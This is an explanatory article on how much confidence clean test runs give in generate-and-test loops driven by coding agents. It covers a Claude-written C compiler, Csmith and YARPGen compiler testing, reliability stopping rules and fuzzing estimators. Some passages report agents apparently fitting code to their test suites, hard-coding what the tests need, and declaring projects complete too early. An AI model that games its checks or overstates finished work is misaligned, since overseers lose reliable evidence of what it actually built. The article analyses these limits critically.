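# Stopping rules and false confidence in automated generate-and-test loops

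## What is a generate-and-test loop, and when does it stop?

A generate-and-test loop is an automated procedure for producing software. A generator writes code, a tester looks for failures, the generator repairs the code, and the cycle repeats until the tester finds no more failures. The generator is now often a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands by itself, and the loop can run unattended for days.

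When the failures stop, the code may be correct, but the tester may also have run out of faults it can find, or the repairs may have fitted the code only to this tester. In each case the user sees the same long list of passed tests. In the 1990s, when people wrote the code, reliability engineers were already working out how much confidence such a list justifies. A coding agent can try again thousands of times for little money, which makes the list harder to interpret.

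### One turn of the loop

John Regehr, a compiler researcher at the University of Utah, ran a loop of this kind in early 2026, and one of the failures from it is small enough to follow by hand. The code under test was a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a processor. Each test of a compiler is a program that the tester compiles and runs to check its output. One test in Regehr (2026) stores 3,357,492,005 as an unsigned 32-bit integer, divides it by 3 and prints the quotient, which should be 1,119,164,001. Without reporting an error, the compiler produced a program that printed something else, which compiler engineers call a miscompilation.

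Regehr used a reduction tool to shrink the failing program to a few lines. He gave the short version to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a repair and a regression test, which stays in the suite so that the same fault cannot come back unnoticed. Then he ran the tester again on fresh programs. One of the faults that Codex repaired was of this type. The compiler treated many unsigned 32-bit numbers as if they would fit into a signed 32-bit integer, but numbers above 2,147,483,647 do not, so the compiler picked the wrong instructions for the division.

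Codex was the generator in this turn. A tester can be a fixed test suite, a program that generates random inputs, a person or another model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built coding systems with a planner, a generator and a separate evaluator agent. An adversarial tester chooses its tests to make this particular code fail. Regehr's tester generated programs without looking at the compiler, so it was not adversarial. *GapForge* (2026) comes closer, because it aims its programs at individual source files of the compiler under test. It found eight crashes and four miscompilations in GCC and LLVM, two production compilers that random testers had been testing since before 2011.

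The tester also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. A crash is easy to recognise, but for most other failures somebody has to supply the right answer, or at least a rule that the answer must obey, and often nobody has written the rule down. As Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out, faults that break only such implicit rules rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A false accept occurs when the tester passes wrong code, either because no test reached the fault or because a test reached it and the oracle accepted the wrong result.

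### Stopping rules

The stopping rule is the condition under which the loop ends and the code counts as accepted. Five are in use.

| Stopping rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | Whether the code works on inputs outside the suite |
| No new failure for *k* rounds | Whether faults remain that this tester triggers rarely or never |
| The budget is spent | Whether the next round would have found a failure |
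| Estimated risk falls below a threshold | Whether the assumptions behind the estimate hold |
| The agent says it is done | Whether the agent is right |

Waiting for *k* quiet rounds means waiting for a clean run, which is a series of tests with no failures since the last change to the code. The count must restart after every repair because the earlier tests ran on a different version of the program, and a repair can introduce new faults.

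Working systems mix these rules. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for its coding agent Claude Code, repeatedly feeds the agent the same prompt until the agent prints an agreed phrase such as "DONE" or the loop reaches a set number of iterations. Neither condition refers to a test result, although the prompt can tell the agent to run tests before it prints the phrase. *Practical Loop Engineering* describes a stricter variant in which a separate evaluator model checks a stated condition each time the agent tries to stop. The extra check is useful because agents can consider a project complete too early, a problem that Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* addressed by having a first agent write a comprehensive list of required features before any other agents began.

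### A compiler built against its tests

The compiler that Regehr tested was written in a loop with no stopping rule. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. A short script started a new session for each agent whenever the old one ended. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and moved on to whatever task seemed most obvious next. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel for three processor families.

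Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wrote that the verifier had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source packages, watched for Claude's mistakes, and designed new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added an automatic check to prevent this. Once the agents passed 99% of the test suite, each tried to get a small real project, such as SQLite or Redis, to compile.

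The Linux kernel was harder because it amounts to a single enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then used GCC as an oracle. A new script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in Claude's share of the files. If it broke, the script moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again to narrow the search. This method missed some pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another technique.

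The final compiler passed 99% of most test suites, including GCC's own "torture" tests, but Anthropic did not present these results as proof of correctness. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's remaining limitations and only partly succeeded; fixes and new features frequently broke what already worked. He warned that people who leave such a system to work alone can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done, when it seldom is. The project's README, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, includes this statement about the code: "None of it has been validated for correctness."

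Chris Lattner, who started the LLVM project, went through the compiler's published source history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he called the compiler real progress and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. But several design choices suggested to him that the agents had optimized for passing tests instead of building general abstractions. He noted that the optimizer re-reads assembly text, where a normal design would work on an internal representation of the program, and that the parser gets some corner cases wrong. He thought the most serious problem was that the compiler appears not to parse system headers, the files that declare what a C program can use from its surroundings, and to hard-code the items its tests need. He concluded that it would not generalize well beyond its test suite.

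The evidence on headers is not solid. Lattner wrote "appears", and the README lists installed system headers as a requirement, though it also warns that its claims may be false. Other false accepts are clearer. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* reports that the compiler accepts many programs that the C standard requires it to reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole structures. A test that compiles a valid program and checks its output cannot reveal this. The same review found that the compiler's code for a standard optimization, computing a repeated expression only once, had no effect on the machine code in the few cases examined. The compiled programs still print the right answers, so an oracle that compares outputs cannot detect the failure.

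### How Csmith and YARPGen recognise a wrong output

Outsiders can check Lattner's prediction about generalization by giving the compiler valid programs that weren't used to build it. Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from Regehr's research group, generate such programs at random. Because each program is new, nobody has written down its correct output, so the oracle has to come from somewhere else.

Every Csmith program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its global variables. As Yang, Chen and colleagues explained in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), the tester compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimization settings, runs the results and compares the checksums. If any differ, at least one compilation is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote shows which is probably at fault.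 This method, called differential testing, needs no known right answer, so it misses any error that all the compilers share. Yang and colleagues thought such errors unlikely, since they had never seen even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Shared errors may be somewhat more likely with the Claude compiler. Lattner believes that Claude in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM into Rust, and a translation can reproduce faults in the original.

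The comparison only works if the program has exactly one meaning. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store, so two correct compilers may give different results. Csmith avoids these operations by analysing the program while writing it and by wrapping risky arithmetic in run-time checks. YARPGen, presented in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020), tracks the value of every variable as it writes and replaces unsafe operations with safe ones, such as by changing an addition that would overflow into a subtraction. It can also use these values to compute the program's expected output without a second compiler. Its designers still preferred differential testing, because anyone shrinking a failing program would otherwise have to correct the expected output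 at nearly every step.

### Eleven repairs and two quiet nights

Regehr became curious about the Claude compiler after seeing a GitHub issue that reported it had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. He tested the compiler with YARPGen and gave each shrunken failure to Codex, with GCC and LLVM available as references and no other guidance. After 11 repairs, an overnight run of around 200,000 YARPGen programs produced no miscompilations. He then switched to Csmith, which he had not used for any of the repairs, and another overnight run of about 200,000 programs also produced none. At the rates in the GitHub issue, the two runs would have found about 10,000 and 28,000 miscompilations.

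The night of Csmith testing is the better evidence. Codex had been repairing failures found by YARPGen, and a patchwork of special cases might have fixed those while leaving the failures Csmith could find. But no Csmith failures remained, which counts against the strongest reading of Lattner's criticism. Regehr similarly noted that the compiler could easily have been so specialized to its first tests that no modest set of repairs would have rescued it. However, Csmith was designed mainly to stress the middle of a compiler, where the optimizations happen, so this result bears little on the complaint about headers.

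The loop was not fully automatic. In one case, the shrinking produced a program with undefined behavior, and Codex went badly wrong trying to "fix" how the compiler handled it. Regehr noticed and threw the work away, but an unattended loop might have kept it.

He concluded that, on the subset of C that the two tools generate, the compiler had been 11 repairs away from "giving a reasonable impression of being correct". He thought it undoubtedly contained more such bugs outside the tools' scope, and he did not know whether Codex's repairs were good in any sense beyond seeming to work. The faults were mostly basic ones, the sort a programmer makes without reading the C standard closely, and he would not expect to find them in a serious compiler.

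Earlier experience supports Regehr's caution. Csmith had once nearly stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM too, and other techniques then found many in both. Livinskii and colleagues concluded that a random tester stops finding bugs because its own biases keep it away from parts of the compiler, not because the compiler has no bugs left. YARPGen went on to find 83 new bugs in GCC and 62 in LLVM.

### What the silence leaves open

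Regehr's two nights of testing leave open how often the repaired compiler still fails on programs of this kind. Two hundred thousand tests without a failure give a statistical upper bound on that rate, but the bound is above zero. Livinskii and colleagues observed that some compiler bugs appear in one random program in a hundred and others in one in a million. A run of two hundred thousand tests would probably miss a bug of the rarer kind.

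Running more tests of the same kind does not show whether those tests could have found the faults that matter. Neither tool, as its designers described it, generates strings or dynamic memory allocation, both of which are everywhere in real C programs. The README also documents a fault that the tests missed. The compiler reads the keyword `_Atomic`, which protects data that several threads share, but then treats the variable as an ordinary one. None of the 11 repairs fixes this, and the 400,000 passes are no evidence against it.

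The loop itself may also have weakened the evidence. Regehr kept making repairs until YARPGen's programs exposed no more bugs, so that result was partly a product of his stopping rule, and he needed Csmith to find out whether it meant anything more. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports on another C compiler that agents wrote, this one for $44 in model charges. It passed 61 of 100 Csmith programs at first and 93 after repairs, and the remaining seven also timed out under an established compiler. A later version still passed all 93. These checks show that the repairs lasted, but because they all used the same 100 programs, they don't show how well the compiler would do on new ones.

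## How low a failure rate does a run of clean tests establish?

Suppose each test of a program fails with probability p, independently of the other tests. Then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 20 tests 82% of the time, but passes 300 tests only about 5% of the time. So if 300 tests have passed, either the failure rate is below 1% or the tester got a result that had at most a 5% chance of happening.

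The same reasoning gives a bound for a clean run of any length. The tester picks an acceptable chance of error, sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to it and solves for p. For a 5% chance of error, which statisticians call 95% confidence, the answer is very close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 99% confidence it becomes the logarithm of 100, about 4.6.) *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for safety engineers. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean tests at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%. Showing that it is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests.

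The confidence level describes the procedure, not any one program. If every draft from a generator fails on 2 inputs in 100, about two drafts in a thousand would still pass 300 tests without a failure, and the tester would declare both better than 1 in 100. Every accepted draft would then be bad, even though the procedure meets its 95% confidence level by rejecting well over 95% of the bad drafts.

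Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe the standard example, which is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings require it. Each such occasion is called a demand. The utility offered its regulator a statistical demonstration, separate from the licensing process, that the system would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. This target was modest because the software had a simpler backup system. The plan was to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. A failure-free run of 4,603 is enough for 99% confidence, because 0.999 to the power 4,603 is just under 0.01.

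Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, thought numbers like these were much too low. At 90% confidence, 45 clean tests are enough to bound the failure rate at 5%, whatever the size of the program, much as a poll of a thousand voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one. The arithmetic is right, but it concerns only how often the program fails on inputs of the kind sampled. Hamlet distinguished "unlikely to fail in use" from "probably correct", and looked for a number of tests that would establish the latter. But a program that fails on one input in a trillion will pass almost any feasible number of random tests, so it can't be distinguished from a correct one by clean tests alone.

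### After a failure and a repair

The zero-failure bound covers a system that passes at the first attempt. If the reactor software failed a demand, the engineers would have to repair it and test again, since no regulator would accept a known fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and give it the same test. Littlewood and Wright showed that this isn't always cautious, because it ignores the failure as well as the demands handled before it. A system that fails on its third demand is probably poor, and the tester should want more evidence for it than for an untested one.

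Their own rule keeps the failures in the count. It starts from a prior distribution, a statement of what the tester believes about p before testing, and in their examples every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After r failures in n demands, Bayes' theorem turns this into a distribution proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. Testing ends when 99% of that distribution lies below 1 in 1,000. Only the two totals matter, so the tester can draw up the requirements in advance:

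| Failures so far | Total demands required |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 10,041 |
| 9 | 18,778 |

A classical calculation without a prior gives totals 1 higher than those in the table, which is why the reactor example needed 4,603 demands rather than 4,602.

Suppose the first failure comes on demand 1,200. With one failure the total must reach 6,635, so the repaired system has to handle another 6,635 − 1,200 = 5,435 demands without failing. (The paper misprints this as 5,335.) If it fails again after 2,500 of these, there have been two failures in 3,700 demands. The required total is now 8,402, so the next clean run must be 8,402 − 3,700 = 4,702 demands long.

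The table shows when a plain restart is too lenient. After a failure on the first demand, the rule requires 6,634 more demands, about 2,000 more than a restart would. If the failure comes on demand 2,033, both require the same number. If it comes later, the restart is stricter, because the rule counts some of the long clean run before the failure.

The rule ignores any improvement from the repair. Littlewood and Wright defended this by arguing that nobody knows how much of the failure rate came from the fault just removed, and some faults contribute almost nothing. They were less comfortable about repairs that introduce new faults. The damage from such a repair has no upper limit, and they admitted that their model leaves it out. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought that the only way to gain confidence in a repair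 was to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by it. Bad repairs are a practical worry with coding agents, since the agents that wrote the Claude compiler often broke working features while fixing others.

### Repeating a test until it passes

Littlewood and Wright gave another reason for distrusting restarts. A system that is put through the 4,603-demand test repeatedly will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs it. A system that fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each attempt, so it needs about a hundred attempts on average. Few people would run a reactor simulator that often, but an automated loop might make a hundred attempts without anyone noticing.

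Short tests make this much worse. Take a program that fails on 5% of inputs, and a loop that tests it in batches of 20 random inputs and stops at the first clean batch. One batch comes up clean 36% of the time. The chance that at least one batch in five does is 89%. The program has not changed at all, and anyone who sees only the last batch sees 20 passes out of 20. (These batches are fresh each time. A generator that retries against one fixed suite can also fit its code to the suite, which is a separate problem.)

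The remedy is to count all the tests. Five batches are 100 tests, and a program with a 5% failure rate will typically fail about five of them. Littlewood and Wright's table works this way, and a system worse than the limit may never pass under it. The table doesn't remove the problem entirely. Every failure opens a new opportunity to pass, so a system at exactly 1 in 1,000 has a more than 1% chance of passing at some point. Statisticians now have methods that allow for this. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on the chance of a new kind of failure that holds however often the developer looks at the results and whenever testing stops.

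### The clean compiler runs in numbers

Regehr's overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs produced no failures. If only that run counts, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.6 divided by 200,000, or about 2.3 in 100,000. If the count also includes the 11 failures he had repaired beforehand, as in Littlewood and Wright's rule, the bound is about 11 in 100,000. At that higher rate, a tester would expect 21 or 22 failures in 200,000 programs and would see 11 or fewer only 1% of the time.

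The argument for the higher figure is that twelve versions of the compiler, the original and one after each repair, each had a chance to get through a night of testing without a failure. If all twelve had failed on 2.3 programs in 100,000, the chance that at least one would get through 200,000 programs is 11%, compared with 1% for a single version. But the higher figure assumes that the repairs achieved nothing, and they plainly achieved a lot, since the original compiler had failed 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth about the final version, though somewhat too favourable.

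The Csmith night is easier to interpret. Because none of the repairs came from Csmith failures, 2.3 in 100,000 applies there with little adjustment.

Both figures are approximate. The 200,000 is a round number, and the calculation counts one failure per repair. The tester may have hit some faults several times before Codex removed them, and counting those repeats would raise the higher bound. The calculation also leaves out the programs that ran before the last repair, and including them would lower that bound.

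### From a failure rate to a forecast

A bound on the failure rate may not be what an overseer, the person who decides whether to accept the code, needs to know. Littlewood and Wright objected that 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that the rate is higher, possibly as high as 1. They thought it rash to treat the system as though its failure rate were 1 in 1,000. They preferred to state the requirement as a forecast, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands all succeed.

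With the uniform prior, the chance that the next m demands all pass after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 clean demands, this is 99% for the next 46 demands but only 82% for the next 1,000. Requiring 99% for the next 46 demands also means that a failure adds more testing. One failure raises the total from 4,602 demands to 9,229, compared with 6,635 in the earlier table. Even a system that fails on the last demand of its first test must then pass a slightly longer test of 4,627 demands. Littlewood and Wright thought this matched the intuition that a failed test is always bad news, and they recommended the forecast version for safety-critical systems.

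Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result for software that runs continuously. If it has run for some number of hours without failing, and the observer had no prior knowledge of it, the odds are even that it will run as long again without failing. Similarly, after one clean night of testing the compiler, there is only about a 50% chance that a second night with the same generator would be clean. On the same assumptions, the residual risk, the probability that the next input triggers a fault not yet found, is about 1 in 200,000. The two figures are consistent, because at that risk another 200,000 programs would produce about one failure on average. Both are somewhat pessimistic, because a uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that the program is entirely correct.

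### What the bound assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance because the international safety standard IEC 61508 covered the subject too thinly. They had heard that many developers wanted to simply plug their operating hours into the formula, and they warned that this generally won't work because its conditions don't hold.

The tests have to be independent. That is a reasonable assumption for a compiler that starts afresh on each program, but much less so for a server that keeps data in memory, or for anything else whose state carries over between tests. Failures in such systems tend to cluster. In the extreme case, where all the tests in a session pass or fail together, ten thousand passes in one session provide only as much evidence as one.

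Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens when the assessor doubts that test results are independent. In some of their scenarios, a system with no failures earns less confidence than one with a few. A long clean run may mean that the software is reliable, but it may also mean that results come in long streaks and the tests fell within a streak of successes. A few isolated failures are evidence against such streaks. Salako and Zhao also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system will eventually lose confidence as clean tests accumulate, which makes testing futile.

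The code and everything it depends on also have to stay unchanged during the run. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not use satellite positioning signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Clean operation in places with a good signal could not have revealed this dependence.

The 3/n bound holds only if the oracle catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, a clean run of n tests limits the rate of *detected* failures to 3/n and the true rate to 6/n. For a kind of failure that the oracle never catches, a clean run gives no bound. Failures are unusually easy to detect in reactor tests, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown and anyone can see whether it did. Differential testing of compilers is less reliable because compilers that share an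 error can produce the same wrong output, and comparing them won't reveal it.

### When real use differs from the tests

The last condition, that the tests follow the operational profile, is usually the hardest to meet. The operational profile is the distribution of inputs that the software receives in real use. Hamlet gave the example of a program that processes radar signals. Real signals are highly structured, and inputs chosen uniformly at random would almost never resemble them. He also doubted that every program has a meaningful profile. If a large program consists mostly of special cases, good behaviour in one predicts little about the others.

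Ladkin and Littlewood insisted that the two input distributions be identical, not merely similar. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode in which the software stops doing its normal job. A supplier's operating records will usually not contain that combination. A new customer whose data occasionally includes it will see failures that don't appear in the records, even though the two sets of inputs match in every other respect.

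Researchers have tried to adjust the bound when the match is imperfect. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, gave formulas that estimate the probability of failure from clean random tests, prior assumptions about the software and information about its inputs. The tester can revise the estimate when the assumptions about the inputs change.

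*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) starts from protection systems like the one at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which was tested on 5,000 simulated demands. Its worked example divides 3,000 clean tests among five classes of demand in proportion to their expected frequency, so the most common class gets 1,500 tests and the rarest gets 6. If the expected frequencies are right, these tests give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 demands.

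If the rarest class turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the bound becomes forty times worse, even though no test has failed. Six clean tests only show that the failure rate within that class is below 39%, and 10.2% of 39% is about 4%. Another 300 tests of the rare class would lower the bound to about 2.2 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests to every class would preserve the original bound as long as no class's share changed by more than ten percentage points. Relatively few extra tests of rare cases can therefore protect the bound against such changes, although the method still assumes that the inputs *within* each class arrive as they do in use.

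A class of inputs with no tests adds its whole share of real use to the bound on the failure rate. This is the main limit on what the compiler results mean in practice, because neither Csmith nor YARPGen generates programs with strings or dynamic memory, which are common in real use. The figure of 2.3 in 100,000 is a rate per Csmith program, and the two clean nights establish no useful bound for the programs people actually write. An adversarial tester deliberately departs from the mix of inputs in real use, looking for those most likely to fail. A clean run from it may well be more reassuring than one from a random tester, but the formula cannot turn that run into a failure rate.

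### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. The figure most often quoted for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such a target. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight averages about ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait for a failure is more than 1.1 million years with one test rig and 114 years with 10,000 rigs.

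Engineers can use reliability growth models to project how quickly failures will become rarer as they remove faults, but reaching the target failure rate can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 faults, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

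Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and engineers remove them first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth finding. After 40 failures in the command and control system they examined, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Data from some other large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

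Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. This calculation depends on independence, which Butler and Finelli pointed out is as hard to verify at this level as the reliability itself. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

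The argument does not apply to systems that can be tested much faster than they receive inputs in use, and this exception matters for coding loops. Butler and Finelli were writing about systems such as flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second in use and which testers can hardly run any faster. They calculated that if a system receives only one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing for the same one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours takes about 16 days. They set such cases aside because these are rarely real-time systems, but compilers and software libraries are not real-time systems either. Showing with 99% confidence that a compiler fails on fewer than one random program in a billion takes 4.6 billion clean tests. At Regehr's pace, that would take 63 years on one setup or 23 nights on a thousand.

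That is expensive but possible, so for this kind of software the main obstacle is now meeting the formula's conditions, not running enough tests. If one real input in a million is of a kind the tests never include, and the program fails on every such input, the true failure rate is a thousand times the target, however many billions of tests have passed.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

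Butler and Finelli treated the software as a black box, but an assessor may have other evidence, such as a proof about part of the design or a good record from earlier products. Bayesian methods can include this evidence in the prior. However, a full prior distribution requires the assessor to assign subjective probabilities across all possible failure rates, and these can determine the result when the tests show few or no failures.

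*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require a full prior. The assessor states only how confident they are that the system already meets an ambitious engineering goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. When there have been no failures, the system under this worst-case prior either only just meets the goal or is only just too unreliable to accept. Each clean test then slightly raises the odds that it meets the goal.

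In their example, self-driving cars must be shown, with 95% confidence, to be as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per hundred million miles. Under the zero-failure bound, this takes 275 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, 69 million miles are enough, because the odds start at 9 to 1 and only have to about double to reach 19 to 1. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

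For the compiler, the prior makes only a modest difference. If the goal is one failure in ten million programs, someone 90% confident in advance that the repaired compiler met it could use the 200,000 clean programs to claim, with 99% confidence, a failure rate below 1.2 in 100,000. Someone only 10% confident in advance could claim a rate below 3.4 in 100,000. The simple bound of 2.3 in 100,000 lies between the two.

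The method cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however many clean tests follow, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better. The worst-case prior also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the least favourable probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. The prior behind that result differs from the one that is least favourable for a bound on the failure rate, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

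The initial confidence also needs a source, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a development method could supply much of it. If we start with no opinion about a method and it succeeds on its first ten products, the chance of success on the eleventh is 11/12, or about 92%. A coding agent can build a longer record much faster than a human team can. But the record counts only if the earlier projects resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

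## Can a tester estimate what it has not yet found?

The zero-failure bound uses only the number of tests and failures. But each passing test also leaves a record of the code it executed, and these records show whether the tests are still reaching new code. If they are, some of that code may contain a fault.

Most research on this question concerns fuzzing, which means testing a program with many automatically generated inputs. Csmith and YARPGen are fuzzers for compilers. Many other fuzzers generate files or strings and watch for crashes, sometimes thousands of times a second, and run until someone stops them. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares the problem to a survey of insects in a rain forest. An ecologist can estimate from a large catch how likely the next insect is to belong to a species not yet caught. In Böhme's main example, each test input corresponds to an insect, and the input's path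 through the program corresponds to the insect's species.

### From rare code to undiscovered faults

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, relate three quantities:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

The discovery probability is the chance that the next input does anything new, whether it triggers a new fault or only runs new code. Because new faults count, this probability is at least as high as the residual risk. The coverage rate is the *expected number* of new things the next input does. An input that reaches 50 new pieces of code counts as one discovery but as 50 new things, so the coverage rate is at least as high as the discovery probability.

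A fault can also remain in code that has run many times without failing. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* therefore splits each path into two species, one for inputs that fail and one for inputs that don't. If no input has failed, every failing species is still undiscovered, so the discovery probability includes the chance of finding one.

The usual estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on German naval codes in the Second World War. The operators picked three-letter sequences from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use one he had not seen. The Good-Turing estimate of that probability is the number of sequences seen exactly once divided by the number of messages. In the Fuzzing Book's simulation, 802 sequences appeared once in 2,000 messages, which gives 40.1%. A check with 1,000 further messages gave 41.2%. The method works because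 things seen only once are rare, and unseen things are probably rarer still.

For software, the tester counts the code elements that exactly one run has executed and divides by the number of runs. In an example from Lee and Böhme's slides, two blocks of code each appear in only one of four runs, so the estimate is 2/4, or 0.5.

Böhme tried the method on libjpeg-turbo, an image library used in browsers, with a popular fuzzer called AFL. The fuzzer found no crashes.

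| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

A tester who waited for a long period without discoveries might have stopped after 12 hours but continued after 24, even though stopping made more sense at 24. The time since the last discovery depends on a single event, and Böhme found that it often changed several times a minute, by a factor of up to 10,000.

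A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer could ever find. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of paths seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After 12 hours, the estimated total was about 6,370 paths, suggesting that the fuzzer had found 78% of them. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. By the later estimate, the fuzzer had already found 91% at 12 hours.

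With no crashes in 124.8 million inputs, the rule of three puts the crash rate below 2.4 in 100 million. That is about thirty times lower than the figure from Good-Turing, which estimates the chance of a new path. Both calculations assume independent inputs, which AFL doesn't produce. Good-Turing is more useful for deciding whether to keep running the fuzzer, because it indicates whether the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour.

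### When new code arrives in bulk

Each run follows exactly one path, so an estimate based on paths can't exceed 1. But a run executes many blocks of code, and blocks often appear together because some can run only after others. In the example from the slides, a fifth run executes four new blocks, which brings the number of blocks seen only once to six. The estimate becomes 6/5, which can't be a probability.

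Lee and Böhme instead count the *runs* that contain at least one such block. Three of the five runs do, so the new estimate is 3/5. The statisticians Ma and Chao developed this method for Chinese poems, where rare characters can appear together in one line.

The difference can be much larger. Lee and Böhme imagine a program in which most runs execute 20 to 30 code elements, but a run that enters a rarely used part executes about 1,000. After 99 runs, four elements have appeared in only one run, and the old estimate is 0.04. Run 100 enters the rare part for the first time, which raises the number of such elements to 1,021 and the old estimate to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. The new estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03, because it counts the runs that contain such an element, and there is only one more of them.

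They tested both estimators on eight open-source programs, including SQLite, libpng and zlib. To get independent inputs, they turned off the part of the fuzzer that learns from earlier runs. They fuzzed each program 20 times and compared the estimates with how often later runs reached new code. The new estimator's median error was one-fifth of the old one's. The error fell most for SQLite, by 98%, and least for libpng, by 5%. Runs of libpng are shorter, so they probably contain fewer blocks that depend on one another.

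A poor estimate can waste a lot of testing time. Suppose a tester wants to stop when the discovery probability falls below 1 in 1,000. For SQLite, it fell below that threshold after about 6 minutes. A tester using the new estimator would have stopped after 7 minutes, and one using the old estimator after almost six hours. Over all the programs and thresholds, the new estimator wasted about one-seventh as much time as the old one. It still did badly on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, where a tester using it would have stopped more than nine hours late.

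Lee and Böhme also fuzzed four programs with bugs that a fuzzer could find within a day, so they could compare the estimates with the actual residual risk. The new estimator's average error was about 40 to 350 times the actual risk, depending on the program, and the old one's was about 120 to 3,600 times. Both estimates were far too high because most newly reached code doesn't contain a fault. Overestimating the risk wastes testing time but doesn't create false confidence.

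### Fuzzers that change their inputs

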